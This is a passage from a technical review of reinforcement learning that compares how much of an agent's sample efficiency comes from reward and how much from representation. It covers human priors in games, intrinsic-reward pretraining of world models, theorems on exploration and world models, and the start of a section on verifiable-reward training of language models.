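People always have prior experience, but researchers can make it less useful. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed how things looked without changing the rules, the reward or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew they should finish quickly but didn't know what the goal was.

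| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Places visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Normal ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects drawn as misleading things, such as enemies as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
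| Empty space filled, and every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

When every cue was removed, players took 11 times as long and moved almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing. Assuming that separate objects are worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave alike mattered more than recognising a key or a ladder. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire this knowledge in roughly the same order as its importance to players. Infants perceive separate objects at about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months.

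Replacing the familiar pictures also removed clues about the reward. In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did so. The pictures therefore gave players both a better representation and a rough estimate of which places were valuable, like the estimates that Gupta and colleagues gave their agents. Such estimates can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess and ended the game, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

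To check that the altered games were not just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave smaller versions to a reinforcement learning agent with an intrinsic reward for curiosity. The agent needed about as many steps without familiar objects or recognisable platforms as with them, but nearly twice as many when similar things no longer looked alike. This is probably because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have a built-in assumption that similar things look alike. These figures average five successful runs, so they leave out any failures.

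The smaller game also shows how much of people's advantage came from familiar pictures. People finished it in about 3,000 actions with normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, whereas the agent needed about 4 million for either. Removing the familiar pictures reduced the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The rest must come from other knowledge, such as how gravity and arrow keys work, or from a better way of learning. People had acquired some of their knowledge with reward, through years of praise, pain and other video games, so the experiment measures the value of all earlier learning, with or without reward.

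*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, EMPA, that was given such knowledge directly. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and assumes that a game consists of rules about what happens when two kinds of object touch. It looks for the rules that best explain what it has seen and uses them to plan. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of 90 games. A neural-network version of Q-learning was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games.

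EMPA still needs a reason to explore. It tries to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, even if this takes a long plan. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this directed exploration with random exploration, the agent failed badly in games that require a long sequence of steps, although its representation was as good as before.

### Rewards that an agent computes for itself

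EMPA's designers wrote its representation of the world by hand. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent can build a reusable representation itself by exploring without a task. They sorted 24 intrinsic rewards into three families and tested each reward in the same agent.

| Family | What earns reward | Number tested |
|---|---|---|
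| Curiosity | Situations the agent predicts badly or is uncertain about | 9 |
| Entropy | Situations unlike those it has visited before | 4 |
| Competency | Actions or skills whose outcomes are easy to tell apart | 11 |

The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's error in predicting the next situation. In the maze with the randomly switching lamps, an agent with this reward could watch the lamps forever, because it can never predict them. A reward for disagreement avoids this problem in principle. The agent trains five predictors and gets reward where their forecasts differ. With enough experience, all five predict that a lamp will be on half the time, so the agent no longer gets reward for watching the lamps.

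Entropy rewards work much like novelty search, but they compare all the situations an agent meets and not just where it ends up.

In a typical competency method, the agent draws a random skill number $z$, acts on it, and earns reward if a classifier can tell from the resulting state $s$ which number it drew:

$$r = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing that number and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to it given $s$. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the classifier can only guess and $\ln(0.5/0.02) \approx 3.2$ if it assigns the right skill a probability of 0.5. The agent therefore learns skills that lead to recognisably different places.

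The experiments tested all 24 intrinsic rewards in three versions of Dreamer from the previous section. DreamerV3 reconstructs observations, while NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer use features instead. The exploring policy trained inside the world model to maximise the intrinsic reward. A separate network learned to predict task rewards, and a second policy learned the task from those predictions.

During pretraining, Keller and colleagues kept gradients from task-reward prediction and from the networks that computed the intrinsic reward from reaching the world model. An intrinsic reward could therefore affect the representation only by changing which experience the agent collected. This separates two of the jobs described in the first section more cleanly than most experiments do.

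The researchers first measured zero-shot control, which is how well the task policy performs before the agent has collected any experience while pursuing the task. The policy still has some information about the task, because the reward predictor has learned from whatever task rewards came up during exploration. On 25 simulated control tasks, where agents received measurements of their own joints, agents that explored for a million steps with many of the intrinsic rewards performed as well as an agent trained on the task itself.

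In another test, curiosity-driven agents explored with a simulated walker in an environment whose built-in task was standing. They were then tested on standing, walking and running, using the same world model for each. A comparison agent had collected its experience while learning to stand. The curiosity-driven agents made their largest gains over it in walking and running. An agent trained on a fixed goal sees mainly what that goal requires, and practice at standing covers little of what an agent needs to learn to run.

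### How many tasks does pretraining need to pay off?

The largest gain came in Craftax, a fast version of the Minecraft-like game Crafter. Agents explored it for 5 million steps, using images as input. Keller and colleagues then discarded the task policy, value network and reward predictor, kept the world model and stored experience, and let each agent practise the task for 500,000 steps. During this practice, task rewards could also change the world model.

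The best combination was DreamerV3 with an intrinsic reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of novelty. One measures how different the current situation is from others in the same episode, and the other how unfamiliar it is across all episodes so far. After the 500,000 steps, this agent collected an average reward of 15.8 per episode, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which needed about 3.11 million steps, or 6.2 times as many, to do as well.

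That multiplier leaves out the pretraining. If pretraining takes $P$ steps, each task then takes $a$ steps, and the same task takes $s$ steps from scratch, pretraining saves experience over $n$ tasks when

$$P + na < ns, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{P}{s-a} = \frac{5}{3.11 - 0.5} \approx 1.9$$

with all steps in millions. Assuming that every task gains as much as the first, the totals are as follows.

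| Number of tasks | Total steps with pretraining | Total steps from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 million | 3.11 million |
| 2 | 6.0 million | 6.22 million |
| 5 | 7.5 million | 15.55 million |
| 10 | 10.0 million | 31.1 million |

For a single task, pretraining adds 2.39 million steps to the total. It breaks even on the second task, and over ten tasks it cuts the total by two thirds. The reduction approaches its 6.2-fold limit only after very many tasks.

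Pretraining is only slightly ahead after two tasks. If the agent trained from scratch actually needed slightly fewer than 3 million steps, pretraining would not reduce the total number of steps until the third task. Keller and colleagues describe their multipliers as estimates, partly because they evaluated the two agents in somewhat different ways. Never Give Up with DreamerV3 was also the best of 72 combinations, and the top result among that many usually benefits from some luck.

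The table also assumes that an agent without pretraining starts each task from scratch, but it could keep the world model from its first task. With pretraining, two tasks take 6 million steps in total. The agent without pretraining would need fewer if it learned its second task in under 2.89 million steps, a saving of just over 7% on that task. The walker experiment suggests that a model built for one task can be a poor start for another, but the researchers tested only one task in Craftax, so nobody knows how much either agent would gain on a second.

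Stored experience complicates the comparison further. Before the pretrained agent starts practising, its new reward predictor and policy train on up to 500,000 stored steps. The predictor can learn only if those steps include task rewards, so the agent starts with reward-labelled experience as well as a world model. Counting all the stored steps as task experience would double the agent's total to a million, still about a third of what the agent trained from scratch needed. To isolate the world model's contribution, researchers would have to test the pretrained agent without the stored steps.

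### Where exploration without a task fell short

Many of the entropy and competency rewards that beat random exploration in the control tasks brought no benefit in Craftax. Competency methods did particularly badly with images. Keller and colleagues suspect that the quantities these methods must estimate, such as how much a state reveals about the skill behind it, become unreliable when observations are complicated.

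The best zero-shot agent in Craftax reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Craftax requires long chains of steps, such as gathering materials, placing a workbench and making a tool. A curiosity-driven agent may see each step without finding the order that leads to a reward, and its world model has to retain information from much earlier events. Images alone don't explain the low score, since agents did well with images in the walker tasks.

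Similar gaps appeared in a simulated kitchen. After a million steps of exploration, an agent rewarded for novelty could open the microwave every time, but none of the 24 rewards led to success with the hinged cabinet. Only one led to any success with the bottom burner, and it did so 20% of the time.

More elaborate intrinsic rewards did not reliably help either. The researchers measured each method's gain after task practice as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task, then averaged it over nine settings. Plain prediction error gained 17.7%, while a version that learned features for its predictions gained 12.8%. The contrastive exploration method of Mohamed and colleagues, which explored robot mazes widely in their own tests, gained only 0.8% after being adapted to this framework. However, an entropy method called Proto-RL gained 25.8%, more than Never Give Up at 23.8%. Curiosity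 was still the strongest family overall.

The best representation also depended on the reward and the task. Reconstruction worked best with curiosity and entropy rewards in Craftax, but competency rewards worked better with the two methods that don't reconstruct images. R2-Dreamer did well on the walker tasks when the agent sensed its joints directly. NE-Dreamer far outperformed DreamerV3 in the memory tasks described earlier but had no such advantage here. The three versions differ in more than their losses, so these results compare whole designs.

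Most surprisingly, more practice in imagination sometimes led to lower scores after real practice. Keller and colleagues gave agents' task policies 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates inside the frozen world model before letting the agents practise the task in the real environment. With the walker, more updates improved both the starting score and the score after real practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the starting score but lowered the score after real practice. At 500,000 updates, the starting score rose no further and the score after real practice fell significantly.

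Keller and colleagues think the world model predicted familiar situations well but not the transitions needed for further progress. Practising in such a model reinforces behaviour suited to what the model already covers, so the policy explores less when it has the chance to learn more. If so, imagined practice is a poor substitute for real experience in unfamiliar places, however easy it is to generate. A high starting score can also be a poor guide to how quickly an agent will learn.

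### Does an intrinsic reward count as reward?

An intrinsic reward is formally still a reward, so Silver and colleagues could point out that the explorers in Craftax were maximising reward the whole time. Tsividis and colleagues likewise note that EMPA's curiosity can take the form of a reward for expected information.

But an intrinsic reward contains no information about the task. It also adds no information about the world, because the agent computes it from observations and predictions it already has. Like the step penalty in the corridor with 20 doors, it helps by leading the agent to places where it will learn more. LeCun could reply that the learning itself still comes from predicting observations.

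In this debate, intrinsic reward's effect on the quality of the experience an agent collects belongs on the reward side, and the world model trained on that experience belongs on the representation side. To help separate the two, Keller and colleagues included a control agent that explored by taking random actions and trained the same kind of world model. Any advantage over this control comes from the intrinsic reward. If the control itself outperforms an agent trained from scratch, that gain comes from its world model and stored experience. Many intrinsic rewards did no better than random actions in Craftax, so having one is not enough.

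The same distinction applies to the rats. Curiosity might explain why the unfed rats explored an empty maze, and a defender of Hull could count it as a reward. But a blind alley is as novel as the correct path on the first visit, so curiosity would have strengthened wrong turns as much as right ones. To head for the food soon after finding it, the rats must also have learned where each turn led.

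## What has been proved about reward, representation and sample efficiency?

A theorem can prove that no shortcut exists for any learner that meets its assumptions, while an experiment leaves open whether a better-designed learner would have done something else. Koenig and Simmons proved bounds of this kind on the step penalty, but only for agents with a separate table entry for each action. Other theorems cover agents that start with a good representation, learn one from several tasks, or need one to be as capable as they are.

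### A good representation and a perfect map

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that the answer to their title's question is no. In their setting, the agent starts with an encoder that turns each state $s$ and action $a$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, called features. The representation is good if a weighted sum of the features predicts the action's value to within a small error $\delta$:

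$$|Q_h(s,a) - \theta_h\cdot\phi(s,a)| \le \delta$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a list of weights for step $h$ of the episode, which the agent has to learn. The total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues showed that there are environments with two actions in which this condition holds for every policy, and yet the number of episodes an agent needs is at least proportional to

$$\min\{|S|,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\}$$

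where $|S|$ is the number of states and $H$ the length of an episode. This is the price of finding, with 90% reliability, a policy that earns within 0.5 of the best possible reward.

The environment in the proof is a tree of passages. At every junction the agent turns left or right, and the passages never rejoin. One dead end contains a reward of 1 and the others contain nothing. With 21 levels, the agent makes 20 turns and can finish in any of 1,048,576 dead ends. Each failed episode rules out only one of them, so the agent needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the reward, even though it already knows the whole layout.

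Du and colleagues give this agent a good representation by assigning each state a random unit vector in a high-dimensional space, whose entries are the state's features. Two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is close to 0, while the dot product of a vector with itself is 1. Exactly one state on each level of the tree lies on the way to the reward. If the weights for that level equal that state's features, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and within $\delta$ of the correct value, 0, for all the others. With $\delta = 0.1$, about 23,300 features are enough to describe the 2.1 million states of the 21-level tree.

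These features work equally well wherever the reward is, so they don't speed up the search. Only the weights depend on the reward's location, and the agent has to learn those from reward. If the features were exact, each visit to a dead end would give an exact equation for the weights, and 23,300 well-chosen visits would determine all of them. An error of 0.1 is enough to make this method fail, because a reward of 0 at one dead end is then compatible with a reward of 1 at almost any other.

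The result depends heavily on the number of features. At an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 2 episodes for 1,000 features, 500 for 10,000 and 2.1 million for 23,300. A large representation can therefore be much less useful than a small one with the same moderate error. Du and colleagues note that modern neural networks often have very many features.

They also proved a similar bound for representations of the policy. In the simplest case, a single feature, +1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, is enough to represent the best policy perfectly, with one sign to learn for each of the 20 junctions. But the agent finds out only whether all 20 signs were right, so it still has about a million combinations to try.

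Several extra conditions make learning efficient again. Du and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Wen and Van Roy that exact value features are sufficient when the environment has no randomness. Expert demonstrations also help, because the agent can copy the right turns instead of searching for them. So does starting episodes from states that cover where the best policy goes, as random starting points did in the corridor with 20 doors. For features that predict transitions, efficient algorithms exist if the errors in the next-state probabilities have a small sum across all states. In the tree, each error can be small, but the errors add up over thousands of states.

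A denser reward would also work. If the agent received 1/20 for every correct turn, it would detect each wrong turn at once and need at most 21 episodes, but the designer would have to know the route, as with the earlier dense rewards. The tree therefore supports the view that reward can limit learning speed even when the representation is good and the map is complete. A map was enough in the 20-door corridor because there were only 21 places to search.

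Du and colleagues argue that their example is not unusual, since almost any random choice of features produces it. But a trained encoder's features aren't random, and in most tasks nearby situations have related values. The tree removes that regularity by placing the reward at the end of one arbitrary branch. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real tasks lack this regularity.

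### Exploring once for every possible reward

The agent in the tree knew the layout but not the reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies the reverse problem. The agent first explores an unknown environment without any task reward. It then receives a complete reward function, which lists the reward for every state and action, and must compute a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best without exploring further. The guarantee must hold for all possible reward functions at once.

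Their algorithm picks one state at a time and gives itself a reward for reaching it, until it has a policy that gets there as often as possible. It skips states that are almost impossible to reach, since these can hardly affect any policy's return. It then uses the resulting policies to try every action in many places and record what follows. The number of episodes grows in proportion to

$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

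times a power of the episode length $H$. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better, because in the worst case every algorithm needs on the order of $|S|^2|A|H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

When the agent knows the reward while it explores, the number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of states, as $|S||A|$. For each action in each state, it has to learn only one number, the average value of the next state. Without a reward, any state might later turn out to be valuable, so the agent has to learn the probability of every possible next state, which adds another factor of $|S|$.

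For 100 states and four actions, the two expressions are 40,000 and 400, leaving out the factors they share. In the worst case, exploring without a reward therefore takes as many samples as learning 100 separate tasks from scratch. In Craftax, by contrast, it took only two tasks for the measured gains from pretraining to make up for the samples it used. The worst case requires actions whose outcomes are spread randomly over many states. In an ordinary maze, each move always has the same result, so one try is enough to learn it and the 100-fold difference disappears.

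A representation can change this comparison. Lu, Huang and Du (2021), in *On the Power of Multitask Representation Learning in Linear MDP*, set out the usual model for studying this, the linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP. It assumes that $d$ features determine both what happens next and what reward the agent gets:

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s'), \qquad r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$$

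If the features are percentages that add up to 100, each action is a mixture of $d$ basic events. For example, pushing a box might have a 70% chance of "the box slides" and a 30% chance of "the box sticks". The vector $\psi(s')$ gives the probability that each event leads to the state $s'$, and $\theta$ gives the average reward for each event.

This assumption is much stronger than having approximately correct values. The value of an action is its reward plus the expected value $V$ of the next state, so without discounting

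$$Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\Big[\theta + \sum_{s'}\psi(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

The bracketed term does not depend on the current state or action, so the same $d$ features give the exact value of every action under every policy. This remains true if the designer replaces the reward with another that is linear in the features. To learn a new task, the agent only has to find $d$ weights for each step. An encoder that left out something relevant to the next state would usually break the assumption.

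Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues used this model in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Given the features, their algorithm explores without a reward in a number of episodes proportional to $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that in the hardest linear MDPs, an agent that knows the reward from the start still needs on the order of $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Exploring without a reward is "no harder" in the sense that both figures grow with the square of $d$. They grow at different rates with the episode length $H$, so for long episodes, knowing the reward might still greatly reduce the number of episodes needed.

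This is consistent with the 100-fold gap for tables. A table is a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair, so the example with 100 states has 400 features, and $d^2$ is 160,000, which is more than Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs without a reward. Tables are easier than the hardest linear MDPs with the same number of features, and for tables, knowing the reward greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

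Wagenmaker and colleagues' theorem still supports the case for representation. Once an agent has the right features, knowing the task while it explores doesn't, in the worst case, make the number of samples it needs grow more slowly with the number of features. However, the theorem assumes the agent is given exact features in advance, and the features in Du and colleagues' tree are only approximate.

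### Learning the representation from several tasks

Lu, Huang and Du removed the assumption that the agent already has the features. Their agent practises on $T$ source tasks before it starts a new one. The tasks may differ in their rewards and in the effects of actions, but the same $d$ features describe all of them. The agent observes each state and action as a much longer list of $D$ numbers and has to learn how to compress it into those features.

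The learning method works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it estimates the values of sampled actions in all the source tasks. It then fits a shared encoder and separate weights for each task to minimise the squared error in predicting those values. For the new task, it keeps the encoder fixed and fits only the $d$ weights.

For a linear encoder, the new policy falls short of the best one by an amount that is at most proportional to

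$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{D^2\kappa d}{NT} + \frac{\kappa d}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is the number of samples per source task, $n$ is the number from the new task, and $\kappa$ measures how badly the samples neglect some of the features. The first term comes from errors in the shared encoder and the second from errors in the new weights. With well-chosen samples, $\kappa$ is about $d$. If the source tasks supply enough data to make the first term negligible, the new task needs on the order of $d^2$ samples. Without source tasks, the corresponding figure is $D^2d^2$.

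Suppose an agent receives 1,000 numbers from its sensors but 10 features would be enough. If we ignore constants and the factors for episode length and accuracy, a new task takes 100 samples with the shared encoder and 100 million without it.

However, the source tasks must together supply about $D^2$ times as many samples as the new task, or 100 million, for the first term to be as small as the second. Pretraining then takes as many samples as learning one task from scratch. If samples are counted as they were for Craftax, pretraining reduces the total from the second new task on.

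The figure for learning from scratch also assumes that the agent tries to learn the encoder from a single task. It could instead skip the encoder and treat all 1,000 inputs as features, since a weighted sum of 10 weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the inputs. Replacing $d$ with $D$ in the rule for a known representation gives 1,000², or a million samples. Compared with this simpler agent, an agent with the shared encoder needs 10,000 times fewer samples for a new task, rather than a million times fewer, and pretraining saves samples overall only after about 100 new tasks. All these figures are upper bounds, so the real break-even point could be much earlier.

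A good encoder doesn't remove the need to explore, because the number of samples a new task needs also grows with $\kappa$. If each of the 10 features is active in a tenth of the samples, $\kappa$ is 10. If one of them is active in only one sample in 1,000, $\kappa$ rises to 1,000, and the new task needs 10,000 samples instead of 100. Lu, Huang and Du note that a new task can require a number of samples proportional to $D$ even when the encoder is almost perfect. They avoid this in the theorem by letting the agent sample any state and action, which is possible in a simulator that can start anywhere but not on a robot, which would first have to reach the state.

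The source tasks must also be varied enough to involve all $d$ features. If none of them depends on a particular feature, the agent has no reason to learn it, and a later task that does depend on it will be hard. This fits Keller and colleagues' finding that practice at standing was poor preparation for running.

Lu, Huang and Du's agent learns its encoder by predicting values, which come from rewards. Their theorem therefore supports the importance of representation, but not LeCun's preference for learning it from observations alone. An agent can use rewards from many tasks to learn a representation that it would learn very slowly from a single task.

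### Why a versatile agent must contain a world model

The theorems so far concern how well an agent will do with a given representation or learning method. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead assume that an agent already does well and ask what it must know.

Richens and colleagues study an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They assume that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random, and that the environment has a finite number of states, each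 reachable from every other, with transition probabilities that don't change.

They proved that anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its actions can work out the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent has to push it 20 times, but first it must raise its left arm to bet that the door will open at most $k$ times, or its right arm to bet that it will open more than $k$ times. The agent succeeds only if its bet is correct.

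A perfect agent chooses the more likely outcome. The chance of at most 13 openings is 39%, so at $k=13$ the agent raises its right arm. The chance of at most 14 is 58%, so at $k=14$ it raises its left, and this switch gives an estimate of 14/20, or 0.7. Each of the 20 pushes involves two subgoals, reaching the door and getting a particular result, and the first action adds one more, so these bets have a depth of 41. At that depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.10 for this door. The bound gets looser as $\delta$ grows because an imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late.

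Repeating this for every action and state gives a complete model of the environment. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it works however the agent was built or trained. The agent doesn't have to master every possible goal, because the proof uses only a small set of bets for each transition.

Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on an agent trained from random experience in an environment with 20 states and five actions. With more training, the agent achieved deeper goals and the recovered model became more accurate. This happened even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

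The theorem doesn't specify a number of samples, but it implies a limit on learning speed. If the agent's choices reveal that the door opens 70% of the time, the agent must have got that information from data or prior knowledge. Estimating such a probability from scratch with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 525 pushes, whether the agent is trained on reward or prediction error. A versatile agent without prior knowledge therefore can't learn faster than it could gather the data for an accurate model.

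Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a main reason for avoiding explicit world models. The first conclusion follows if "model-free" means lacking the information in a model. But the theorem doesn't require a separate component that makes predictions, and it doesn't show that an agent learns the information faster from a self-supervised loss. An agent trained only on rewards for many different goals would also have to learn this information. Silver and LeCun could both accept the theorem and still disagree about training.

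### What one goal requires

With $n=1$, the bound divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step and still reveal nothing about any single probability, so this is not just a weakness of their method. The agent only needs to know which action is best. If pushing a door works better than pulling it, the right choice is the same whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is perfect. Goals that span more steps reveal the probability because the agent must compare how often something happens with a series of thresholds.

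An agent with one long-term goal falls between these cases. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much its behaviour reveals. They start from complete ignorance, in which all possible transition probabilities are equally likely, and then learn which policy is optimal for a known reward. In an environment with $N$ states and $m$ actions, this provides exactly

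$$N\log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment. The proof uses a symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one of them is best into an environment where the other is. Each of the $m^N$ policies is therefore optimal in an equally large share of environments, and learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of $m^N$.

In an environment with 100 states and four actions, the policy provides 200 bits, two per state to identify the best action. A full model of that environment has 39,600 independent probabilities. One goal therefore requires the agent to know something about every state, but far less than the varied goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem require.

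An optimal policy provides 200 bits about the environment for every reward that isn't constant across all states. A dense reward may lead the agent to an optimal policy much sooner than a sparse one, but it doesn't change this amount. The result applies only to policies that are exactly optimal and choose one action for each state. The agent's network may also contain more knowledge than its actions reveal.

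### Weaker assumptions and objections

Real agents often act partly at random, can't see everything and fail badly at some goals. Several papers from 2026 extend the world-model theorem to such agents.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the bets and allows random choices. The recovered model is then accurate on average, and its guaranteed error has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of attempts in a bet. The other doesn't shrink and is at least as large as the average failure rate. With an average failure rate of 2%, the guaranteed error never falls below 0.02, however long the bets are. The average error can also be small when the model is badly wrong about a rare event.

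Nayebi also proved a result about memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but a door at the end opens 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the corridors has to make the same bet in both about whether the door will open. That bet is the best possible in one corridor but succeeds only a ninth as often as the best bet in the other, for an average shortfall of 44%. An agent with a smaller shortfall must remember which corridor it is in, at least some of the time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise considers agents that observe only their own history, so any knowledge of their environment must be in memory.

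Nayebi calls such results "selection theorems" because success at a family of tasks selects for particular internal structure. If no task depends on the difference between two situations, an agent can succeed without representing that difference. This supports part of the argument for reward, since the tasks determine which distinctions an agent must make. It also fits Allchin's finding that agents rarely earned a high reward without learning the hidden state.

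Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that never act at random. Each goal offers a choice between two sequences of events, and the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original bound. For agents that do act at random, the proof works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two opposite bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

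Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can achieve such a goal without noticing, but it has to know the true probabilities to choose the better bet. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, because the proof lets it wander at random for any length of time between attempts.

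Another objection is that perhaps no imperfect agent is as versatile as the theorem requires. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that choose actions from the current state and goal alone and never act at random. It proves that if such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, the agent fails more often than that at some goal, though the goal may be very deep. Small weaknesses can compound, so an agent that does 95% as well as possible at one subgoal would do only about 8% as well as possible at a sequence of 50 such subgoals.

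Richens and colleagues' bound still holds for any fixed depth. They also point out that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it keeps to that rate at great enough depths. But Lu and Wu's result implies that an imperfect agent of this kind can't keep to any fixed rate at every depth, so its behaviour may never guarantee an accurate model of everything.

Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well at goals that depend on a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if the rest of its world model is wrong. This is closer to how people use agents. An online shopping agent needs an accurate model of the login page and the checkout form, but not of most other pages. However, their certification procedure checks the agent's answers against the true probability, so it can confirm that the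 agent knows a transition only if the tester already knows that probability.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent competent at a limited set of aims must have a partial world model covering the actions that matter for those aims. Planning with a partial model can also be exponentially faster than planning with a full one, though this saves computation, not interaction with the environment.

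## In language models, how much comes from the pretrained model and how much from the reward?

Language model training separates the two factors into stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This self-supervised stage produces the base model, which reinforcement learning then adjusts to earn rewards. Researchers can change one stage without changing the other, but pretraining supplies both a representation of text and a policy that already gives good answers some probability.

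### Learning from answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. For a math problem, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding task, it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the first section's terms, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward is sparse because it comes only at the end.

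Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe GRPO, the algorithm that most of the experiments below use. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and the program gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer from the group's average reward $m$ and its standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. If one answer in a group of eight passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If none or all of the eight pass, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

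If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight answers passes is $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 25% at $p = 3.5\%$ and 4% at $p = 0.5\%$. A model that never succeeds is in the same position as the Q-learning agent before its first escape. Pretraining helps by making the first success far more likely than random tokens would.

### Raising the starting probability or grading partial progress

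Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied both factors in one set of experiments. The main task was to produce a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates. They used three versions of each of four Qwen models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They left the first version unmodified and fine-tuned the second on film lines, with the quotation making up 20% of the examples, to make the quotation more likely. They trained the third to avoid the quotation, which pushed its probability to almost zero.

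Each version then trained with a sparse or a dense reward. The sparse reward was 1, minus a deduction for extra words, if the answer contained the exact quotation, and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was $1 - D/n$, where $D$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the quotation and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two.

They repeated the experiment with one competition math problem and a fifth model. The table gives the probability of success before and after reinforcement learning.

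| Model and version | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen2-7B, raised | 28.75% | 99.6% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, raised | 14.04% | 98.7% | Lower than with sparse reward |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, raised | 7.96% | 92.5% | Over 90% |
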